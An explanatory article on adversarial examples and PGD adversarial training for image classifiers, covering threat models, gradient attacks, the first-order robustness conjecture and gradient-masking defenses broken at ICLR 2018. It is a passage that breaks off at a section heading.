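# Does adversarial training against strong gradient attacks give real robustness?

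## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the claim in dispute

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, a program repeatedly alters the inputs to cause mistakes, and the model learns the correct answers for the altered inputs. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers. Since 2017 the usual program has been projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that uses the model's own gradients to find harmful changes. Models trained this way withstand many attacks that defeat ordinary models, but researchers disagree about how far this protection extends.

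An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers had shown by 2004 that such inputs exist for spam filters, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name and reported the same weakness in deep neural networks that classify images.

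### A digit classifier and its weakness

A neural network that reads handwritten digits serves as an example here. Its images come from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers between 0 (blank) and 1 (full ink). It returns ten scores, called logits, one for each digit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten.

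Suppose the network receives a 3 and gives the digit 3 a logit of 4, the digit 8 a logit of 2, and every other digit a logit of −2. Softmax then assigns a probability of about 87% to 3 and about 12% to 8. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct digit, here about 0.14. An attacker who swapped the two leading logits would raise the loss to about 2.14, and the network would classify the 3 as an 8.

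Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small digit-recognition network in the ordinary way and measured a clean accuracy of 99.2%. They then altered the test images with a simple one-step attack that changed no pixel's value by more than 0.3, and accuracy fell to 6.4%.

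Random changes do much less harm. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, well-chosen changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, left 51% of the answers correct. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation based on a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the sum rises by about 23.5. The contributions of random noise have mixed signs and mostly cancel. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for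 small, well-chosen changes to add up in the same way.

### Threat models

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, because an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8 and always change the answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and adds that without one a defense is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, one particular wrong answer.

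For images, the main limit on capabilities is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the attacker may make to an input. A norm supplies the measure of size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and the L1 norm is the sum of all the absolute changes. The choice matters a good deal, as two changes to a digit image show:

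| Change to the 784 pixels | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel moves by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235.2 |

An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows the change to the whole image but not the single black dot, while an L2 budget of 1 allows only the dot. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that no such distance measures human perception perfectly. Researchers use these norms largely because they are precise and easy to compute with.

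The usual L∞ budget on MNIST is 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is large, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people can easily read digits with changes of 0.25. The natural upper limit is 0.5, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than that can turn any image uniformly gray. Mądry and colleagues pointed this out in criticizing an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

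The other standard test collection is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 color images in ten classes, such as ships and frogs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The usual L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 levels on the common 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses this budget and an L2 budget of 0.5. Researchers choose such limits so that no allowed change should alter the image's correct label.

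The rules also cover what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack the attacker either sees only the model's outputs or works on a different model. In the second case, called a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target, which often works because different networks tend to share weaknesses. In the *mnist challenge*, for example, a public contest to break the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the organizers released the training code and the network's design, kept the weights secret, and let contestants change each pixel by at most 0.3.

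Researchers usually test defenses against white-box attacks, even though real attackers seldom have full access to the model. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when its opponents know how it works. A defense that survives white-box attacks should also survive black-box attacks, but the reverse does not follow.

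### Two gradient attacks

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. For the digit network this gradient is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, and each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets darker with ink. The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear explanation:

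$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. If the loss were linear within the budget, no other change of that size could raise it more. But a neural network's loss is not linear, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may stop raising it partway through the step.

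PGD takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Π denotes projection, which brings the image back to the nearest allowed one. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel separately. The table shows one step on four pixels, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.10, which is larger than usual to make the clipping easy to see.

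| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Allowed range | 0.00 to 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.65 to 1.00 |
| Current value | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Gradient | +0.80 | −0.02 | −1.50 | +0.30 |
| After the step | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| After projection | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Pixels A and C exceeded the budget, so the projection returned them to its limit. Pixel D stayed within the budget but left the range of valid pixel values. Pixel B moved as far as pixel C, although B's gradient was 75 times smaller, because the update uses only the sign of each gradient.

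PGD may end in different places depending on where it starts, so researchers often restart it from new random points and count the attack as successful if any run finds an error.

### Training against the attack

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network, but their method of generating the examples was slow. FGSM was fast enough to make this kind of training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an even mixture of clean and FGSM losses, and its error rate on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

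Mądry and colleagues put the method into a general form. They proposed to choose the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

where S is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the trainer's problem: find weights for which even that worst loss is small on average over the data. FGSM and PGD are two ways of approximating the inner part, and a poor approximation can be worthless. When Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, it classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images correctly and none of those altered by PGD.

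Their own procedure, PGD training, repeats the following loop:

1. The program draws a batch of training images with their labels.
2. It attacks each image with PGD, using the network's current weights. On MNIST the attack takes 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3; on CIFAR-10 it takes 7 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. It computes the loss on the altered images, with the original labels as the correct answers.
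4. It computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to lower it.

The weights change after every batch, so old adversarial examples become outdated, and the program makes new ones each time it trains on an image. This takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, the program computes 40 gradients for the attack before the one it uses to improve the network. The network also needs more capacity than it would for ordinary training. In these experiments, very small networks gave the same answer for every image.

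A change in the weights alters the loss on the current adversarial image and may also alter which image is the worst one. The weight update in the loop ignores this second effect. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly. Common network components make the loss non-smooth at some points, and PGD finds local maxima, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but perhaps not the highest overall. Mądry and colleagues answered that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, so the updates evidently work. That observation supports the optimization against PGD, but it doesn't show what happens at allowed images that PGD never reaches.

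### The claim

In theory, the min-max objective gives a strong guarantee. If the largest loss over all allowed changes to an image is small enough, no allowed change makes the network misclassify the image, whatever method the attacker uses. But PGD finds only the loss at the point where it stops, and the true maximum may be higher.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find "significantly better local maxima" than PGD finds. If so, a network trained to resist PGD should resist all such first-order attacks. Their main evidence was that PGD reached similar loss values from as many as 100,000 random starting points. They granted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, but argued that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

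They compared this restriction with cryptography, where security holds only against attackers with limited computing time. The parallel is loose, because a limit on computing time binds every attacker, whatever the method, while nothing forces an attacker to use only first-order information. They defended the restriction by arguing that nearly all optimization in machine learning relies on first-order methods, so the class covers what people could do in practice at the time.

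The paper makes claims of different strengths. The abstract describes a guarantee that would protect against any adversary, the conjecture concerns first-order adversaries, and the conclusion expresses hope that robust networks may be within reach. A critic can refute the broadest claim without refuting the conjecture. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD as the standard reference attack for L∞ robustness.

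### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the attacks tried. The true figure is the share for which no allowed change causes an error. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, since anyone can check that it misclassifies the altered version. A failed attack may mean that no harmful change exists, or that the search stopped too early, took steps of the wrong size or followed a misleading gradient (gradient masking). Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

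Mądry and colleagues' results for their PGD-trained digit network show that the bound changes with the attack. Every row uses the same network and a budget of 0.3, and only the attack differs.

| White-box attack | Starting points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

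Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated accuracy under attack by more than six points. The strongest attack in the table gives a better estimate, but the table doesn't show how much lower a different attack would push accuracy. When the researchers computed the changes on a separately trained copy of the network and transferred them, the same 100-step, 20-start attack left accuracy at 95.7%, which illustrates how much a black-box test can overstate robustness. On CIFAR-10, their best network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, compared with 3.5% under attack for an ordinary network of the same design. They called the gain significant but the level of robustness "still far from satisfactory".

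Published figures for robust accuracy have often proved too high. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and reports lower robust accuracy than the original papers had claimed in all but one of 49 cases.

Checking every allowed change to an image is infeasible. Within a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of allowed versions of one image can have nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Mathematical proofs can instead provide a lower bound, called verified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no allowed change causes an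 error. Verified accuracy may be lower than the true robust accuracy because a proof method can fail on an image that is in fact safe.

### Three meanings of "real" robustness

People who ask whether adversarial training gives real robustness may be asking whether any known attack within the threat model lowers accuracy well below the reported figure. For the digit network, such an attack would have to push accuracy well below 89.3% without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. Repeated failed attempts by skilled attackers can build confidence that nobody has such an attack, though a single success would be enough to show otherwise.

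The claim that no such attack exists, known or unknown, is stronger. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender must rule out every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Only proof can establish the stronger claim, and Carlini and colleagues add that the available proofs usually cover a specific set of images, so a proof for 10,000 test digits gives no guarantee for a new digit.

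People who run working systems want to know whether the protection holds against what attackers actually do. Proof that no harmful change exists within a pixel budget would not settle this, because attackers need not stay within the budget. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing webpages had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimization. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, some by people wearing masks or showing pictures of someone else.

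A network can thus be robust within its L∞ budget and still fail in use, while one that is not robust may last for years if nobody with the necessary skill has a reason to attack it. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless defend work on small, norm-limited changes, arguing that a model that cannot withstand them will almost certainly lack robustness under more realistic threat models, where the attacker has more freedom.

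## Can one gradient attack stand in for all attacks?

The theoretical case for PGD training requires that PGD come close to the highest loss any allowed change can produce, and that the weight updates lower that highest loss. Mądry and colleagues supported the first requirement with experiments and the second with a theorem from the 1960s. If both held, a network that resists PGD should also resist other attacks within the budget, or at least those that rely on gradients.

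### What 100,000 restarts can exclude

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, continuing every run until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinary and PGD-trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers, and they were much lower for the PGD-trained networks.

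The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, and their changes to the input were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show the same pattern of distant end points with similar losses. The loss thus seems to have many separate peaks of almost equal height.

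This evidence covers only the peaks that PGD can reach. Suppose that a share p of all starting points would lead PGD to a higher peak. The probability that R random starts all miss it is

$$(1-p)^R$$

Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest share that R misses leave open at 95% confidence.

| Starting points, all of which miss | Largest share p left open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
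| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

So 100,000 misses put p below about 3 in 100,000, but only for that image and that network. The same formula gives a much weaker bound for the whole dataset. Even if the researchers had drawn the five images at random, finding no higher peak within PGD's reach for any of them would only show, at the same confidence level, that at most about 45% of all images have one.

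A peak can also be high and hard to reach. Consider an attacker who may change a single number by an amount δ between −0.3 and 0.3, and suppose that the loss follows straight lines between these points:

| δ | −0.300 | −0.100 | 0.294 | 0.297 | 0.300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the correct digit | 90% | 61% | 90% | 5% | 90% |

The wide peak at −0.1 is harmless because the correct digit keeps a probability of 61%. The narrow peak at 0.297 causes an error. With very small steps, PGD climbs the wide peak from every start below 0.294, which is 99% of the range. Twenty random starts would have an 18% chance of finding the narrow peak, and 300 starts would have a 95% chance.

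Larger steps can miss the narrow peak even from a good start. With steps of 0.01, the size used in MNIST training, a run that starts at 0.295 moves to 0.305, and projection moves it back to 0.300. The loss there rises to the left, so the next step lands on 0.290, past the narrow peak, and later steps lead to the wide one.

A peak this narrow requires a very steep loss when the attacker controls one number, but not when the attacker controls 784 pixels. A box-shaped region that spans 98% of the allowed range of every pixel contains only 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the starting points, or about 1 in 7.6 million, so 100,000 random starts would probably all fall outside it. The regions from which PGD reaches a given peak don't have to be boxes, and a region that depends on only a few pixels could be much larger. The calculation therefore shows only that random restarts could easily miss hidden peaks, not that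 such peaks exist.

Small differences in loss can matter too. For nearly 3% of the test images, Mądry and colleagues' 40-step attack on the digit network failed with one start but succeeded with 20.

### A higher loss is not always an error

Attackers want errors, but PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that these two goals can conflict. For example, with ten classes, one allowed change to the input might give the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The network still answers correctly, with a loss of 2.21. Another allowed change might give the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, which causes an error with a loss of only 0.71. Between these two changes, an attack that perfectly maximized the loss would choose the first and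 miss the error.

With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 always means a correct answer and a loss above 2.30 always means an error. Between those values, the answer can be right or wrong. A small worst-case loss in the min-max objective therefore still guarantees robustness, but even an attack that perfectly maximizes cross-entropy could fail to fool a network that is not robust.

Robey and colleagues proposed an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack". For each wrong class, it maximizes the difference between that class's logit and the correct class's logit, then keeps the largest result. If some allowed change causes an error, the true maximum of this difference is positive. BETA still searches for that maximum with gradients, so, like PGD, it can get stuck at a lower local maximum.

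In the university course *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2023) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with ten-step PGD. The network's best robust accuracy was 46.7% under ten-step PGD, 45.9% under 40-step PGD and 43.6% under ten-step BETA. BETA needs about nine times as many gradients as PGD with the same number of steps, so the attacks did not use equal computation. Still, quadrupling PGD's steps closed only about a quarter of the gap between ten-step PGD and BETA.

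Training against BETA made little difference to the best result, which was 44.5% under the same BETA attack. It made more difference at the end of training, when the BETA-trained network scored 44.4% and the PGD-trained one 40.2%. The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy on test images had declined late in training, which is called robust overfitting. The mismatch between loss and error seems to make a difference of a few points in testing, and may also make training less stable, but it does not make PGD training useless.

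### Danskin's theorem and its correction

The second part of the theoretical case concerns the weights. For one image, let φ be the highest loss that an allowed change can produce:

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training should move the weights θ in a direction that lowers φ. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h:

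$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here S* is the set of changes that tie for the highest loss. If only one change gives the highest loss, φ has an ordinary gradient, which equals the gradient of the loss at the altered image. Mądry and colleagues invoked the theorem because PGD training uses this gradient.

Most image classifiers don't have the smooth loss the theorem requires, because they contain ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The loss has kinks where a unit switches between the two. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks occupy no volume, so training should never land on one. That is plausible for randomly chosen images but less so for the ones that maximize the loss. Between kinks, the logits are linear in the pixels, so cross-entropy is a convex function of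 the image, and a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of its region. Those corners lie at the limits of the budget or on kinks.

A more general version of the theorem allows non-differentiable points, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that it still requires at least one true maximizer. If the attack returns a point with lower loss, the resulting update can be zero, which stalls training.

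PGD finds only local maxima, but Mądry and colleagues argued that one can shrink the budget to a region where PGD's result has the highest loss and apply the theorem there. The theorem then guarantees that the update lowers the loss on that adversarial image, but it guarantees nothing about the rest of the original budget.

Their appendix also claimed that when several changes tie for worst, the gradient at any one of them is enough to lower φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. The original proof showed that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient. Its conclusion, that φ falls when they move the opposite way, follows for a smooth function, but at a kink φ can rise in both directions.

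Cevher, who co-wrote the correction, illustrates the error with a single weight θ and the loss θδ, where δ can be anything from −1 to 1. The highest loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so training moves θ below zero, which raises the highest loss.

In that example no update could have helped, because |θ| was already at its minimum. The same failure can occur where improvement is possible. Suppose that two altered versions of a 3 tie for the highest loss in a network with two weights. The gradient with respect to the weights is (2, 1) for version A and (−1, 1) for version B. For a small step, the losses change in these proportions:

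| Update | Change in the weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against A's gradient | (−2, −1) | −5 | +1 | rises |
| Against B's gradient | (1, −1) | +1 | −2 | rises |
| Against ⅓ of A's plus ⅔ of B's | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | falls |
| Against A's, then against B's | (−1, −2) | −4 | −1 | falls |

Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which works like the third row. It generates several adversarial examples for the same image and, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. Near ties are probably common, because the restart experiment found many changes that were far apart but had almost the same loss. That result makes PGD look reliable as an attack, but it also weakens the proof that one attack per image is enough for training.

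The practical effect has been modest. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training in networks with smooth units and no batch normalization (a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network). PGD still performed better in networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher concludes that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

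The last row of the table suggests one possible reason. PGD training attacks each image many times from new random starts, so it may update against A one time and B another, and together the two updates lower both losses. In any case, the false corollary does not invalidate any measured robust accuracy, because a network's robustness depends on its final weights, whatever procedure produced them.

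Other results on whether training converges come with conditions. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves convergence when the attack finds an approximate maximizer, but the proof assumes a smooth loss, which ReLU networks lack. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies an idealized version in which attacker and defender take turns playing their best response to each other. It proves that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier and even when a robust solution exists. PGD training takes small steps instead of computing a full best response, so the result does not apply to it directly, but it does show that repeated attack and defense need not end in robustness.

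### Hard and easy searches

An exact search would remove the uncertainty about PGD, but it is computationally hard in general. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks, such as whether they have no adversarial examples within a budget, is NP-complete. No known algorithm can always complete this check in time polynomial in the size of the network.

The search is difficult because each unit can switch on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and the search is easy, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each unit. One layer of Mądry and colleagues' digit network has 1,024 units, which allows up to 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations. Many of these cannot occur within a small perturbation budget, and exact methods save time by excluding them in groups.

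This hardness does not protect a model, because it describes the worst networks of a given size, while an attacker targets one particular network and needs only one harmful change to an input. For example, a single FGSM step fooled an ordinary digit network on most test images.

The hardness result also doesn't refute the conjecture about PGD. If PGD could efficiently find an adversarial example in every ReLU network that has one, it would solve all NP problems efficiently, which most computer scientists consider impossible. So there are almost certainly networks on which PGD fails. The hardness proof builds such networks by encoding logic puzzles in their weights, and training on images doesn't necessarily produce anything similar. The conjecture is best read as a claim about trained networks. Only experiments can support that claim, including comparisons of gradient attacks with provably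 optimal ones.

For some simple models, theory shows that the worst attack is easy to find. In a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst L∞-bounded change in one step. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* notes that training a linear model this way is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to two-layer networks. They replace the attacker's usual loss, which is an upper bound on the error, with a lower bound, and prove that PGD then converges. Their guarantee for the whole training process also requires data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that a bound on the curvature of a network's outputs makes it possible, under some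 conditions, to compute the exact worst change within an L2 budget. None of these results covers the deep ReLU networks on which Mądry and colleagues based their conjecture.

### The comparison with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues cited a cryptographic model in which the attacker can solve only problems that take polynomial time. They limited the attacker's method instead, arguing that researchers did not yet understand the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems.

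The comparison with cryptography holds in that both fields give up on security against an all-powerful attacker and specify a weaker one, but the differences are larger. A cryptographer typically proves that anyone who breaks a system could also solve a problem, such as factoring large numbers, that experts have tried and failed to solve efficiently. No comparable proof shows that anyone who successfully attacks a PGD-trained network could also solve a problem believed to be hard. The NP-completeness result doesn't provide such a proof, because it concerns only the worst case, and cryptography needs problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key.

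The work required also differs. In cryptography, a longer key typically adds a little work for the user and an enormous amount for the attacker. In PGD training, the defender must compute every extra attack step on every training image, each time the image is used. The strongest attack on the digit network, with 20 starts of 100 steps, needed only about 2,000 gradients per image, and the network misclassified 10.7% of the test images under it, a failure rate at which a cryptographic system would be considered broken.

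Mądry and colleagues also expected attackers without gradients to be weaker, since they have less information. But gradients can be misleading, and Square Attack, which tries random changes instead of using gradients, later beat gradient attacks on some MNIST networks.

### Second-order attacks

If first-order information is the limit, an attacker might try second-order information, which describes how the gradient itself changes from point to point. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, designed such an attack for adversarially trained networks. They observed that this training tends to make the loss nearly flat around the original image, so the gradient there is small and gives little guidance. If the gradient is zero, a small change r alters the loss by about

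$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{T} H r$$

where H, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives. For an MNIST image it has 784 rows and 784 columns. The most harmful direction is the one in which the loss curves upward most strongly, but computing it exactly at every step would be slow.

Li and colleagues therefore approximated it by starting from a random direction and estimating the effect of the Hessian from the difference between two gradients, one at the current image and one at a slightly shifted image. They assumed the first gradient was zero, so only the second remained. The final attack makes many copies of the image with random noise added, averages the gradients at those copies, and takes a PGD step in the resulting direction.

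Despite its name, the attack computes only first derivatives, so according to the conjecture it should not do much better than PGD. Each step also takes more computation, since averaging over 20 noisy copies would require 20 gradients instead of the one PGD uses.

*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested the attack on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and an L2 budget of 4. It examined both PGD training and TRADES, a variant that also penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images.

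| Training | Norm in training | Norm in test | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under second-order attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | L∞ | L∞ | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| TRADES | L∞ | L∞ | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| PGD training | L2 | L2 | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| TRADES | L2 | L2 | 91.7% | 81.7% |
| PGD training | L∞ | L2 | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | L∞ | L2 | 91.7% | 3.2% |

Where training and test used the same norm, the new attack gained about one point or less in three of the four cases and ten points in the fourth. The attacks had equal budgets but did not use equal numbers of gradients, so these figures do not show that the second-order attack is better for the same amount of computation. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, used approximate second-order information for a different purpose, to reduce the number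 of gradient computations an attack needs.

The last two rows are much harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Both attacks searched the same L2 budget on the same networks using only first derivatives, yet PGD missed nearly all the adversarial examples that the other attack found. PGD gave a score of 92.8% for a network whose true robust accuracy was zero, so the test failed completely, although extra computation may explain part of the difference between the attacks. An L2 budget of 4 is large for MNIST, and Mądry and colleagues noted that changes of about this size can confuse people too. But even at a budget of 2, the second-order attack reduced accuracy to 41%.

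The effect did not carry over to color photographs. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.39, the 2018 second-order attack lowered the accuracy of an L∞-trained network only from 69% to 63%. Li and colleagues suggested that training on these larger images had not flattened the loss in the same way.

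## How training can hide weaknesses from gradient attacks

A network with no robustness can score well against PGD, as the L2 tests on MNIST showed. A common reason is gradient masking, where harmful changes exist within the budget but the gradient does not lead the attack to them.

A gradient describes only what happens very close to an image. Suppose that a classifier first rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. A value of 135 becomes 128, and so does 135.1, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But 137 becomes 144, so adding two levels to 135 changes the value that reaches the network by 16. A budget of 8 levels is enough to push nearly every value across a rounding threshold, so the weakness remains even though PGD fails.

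Masking can also arise without any such step, when training adjusts the weights until following the gradients no longer produces strong attacks. This can happen in adversarial training because it only lowers the loss on the images its attack produces. If the attack starts to fail, those images become easy to classify, and the loss falls just as it would if the network had become robust.

### Nine defenses from one conference

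Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, under each paper's own threat model.

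The obfuscation took three forms, each with its own remedy:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step like rounding. The attacker runs the real step forward but replaces it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense makes random choices. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
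- Vanishing or exploding gradients become uselessly small or large, typically because the defense repeats a computation many times. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

The table lists all nine defenses. Six were for CIFAR-10, one was for MNIST, and two were for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The rows are not a ranking, because the datasets and budgets differ.

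| Defense | Method | Gradients | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects altered images by their distance from neighbors | Shattered | – | 5% |
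| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Stochastic | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from a generator network | Vanishing | – | 55% |
| PGD training | Trains on PGD examples | Not obfuscated | 45.8% | 47% |
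| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier network | Not obfuscated | 16% | 15% |

Adversarial examples exist among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce, so a perfect version of the defense would leave them unchanged and fail. The actual version reproduces images imperfectly, which disrupted many of the attacks.

Some of the original papers had ruled out the attack that later succeeded. The paper that proposed random resizing called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging gradients over those choices reduced accuracy to zero.

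Thermometer encoding shows how masking can undermine adversarial training. With ten levels, the method writes a pixel value of 0.66 as 1111110000. This code has no useful gradient, so its designers built a special attack for it, trained a network against that attack and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. The special attack was too weak to train against. The designers' own tests had already suggested this, since adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%.

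### Warning signs

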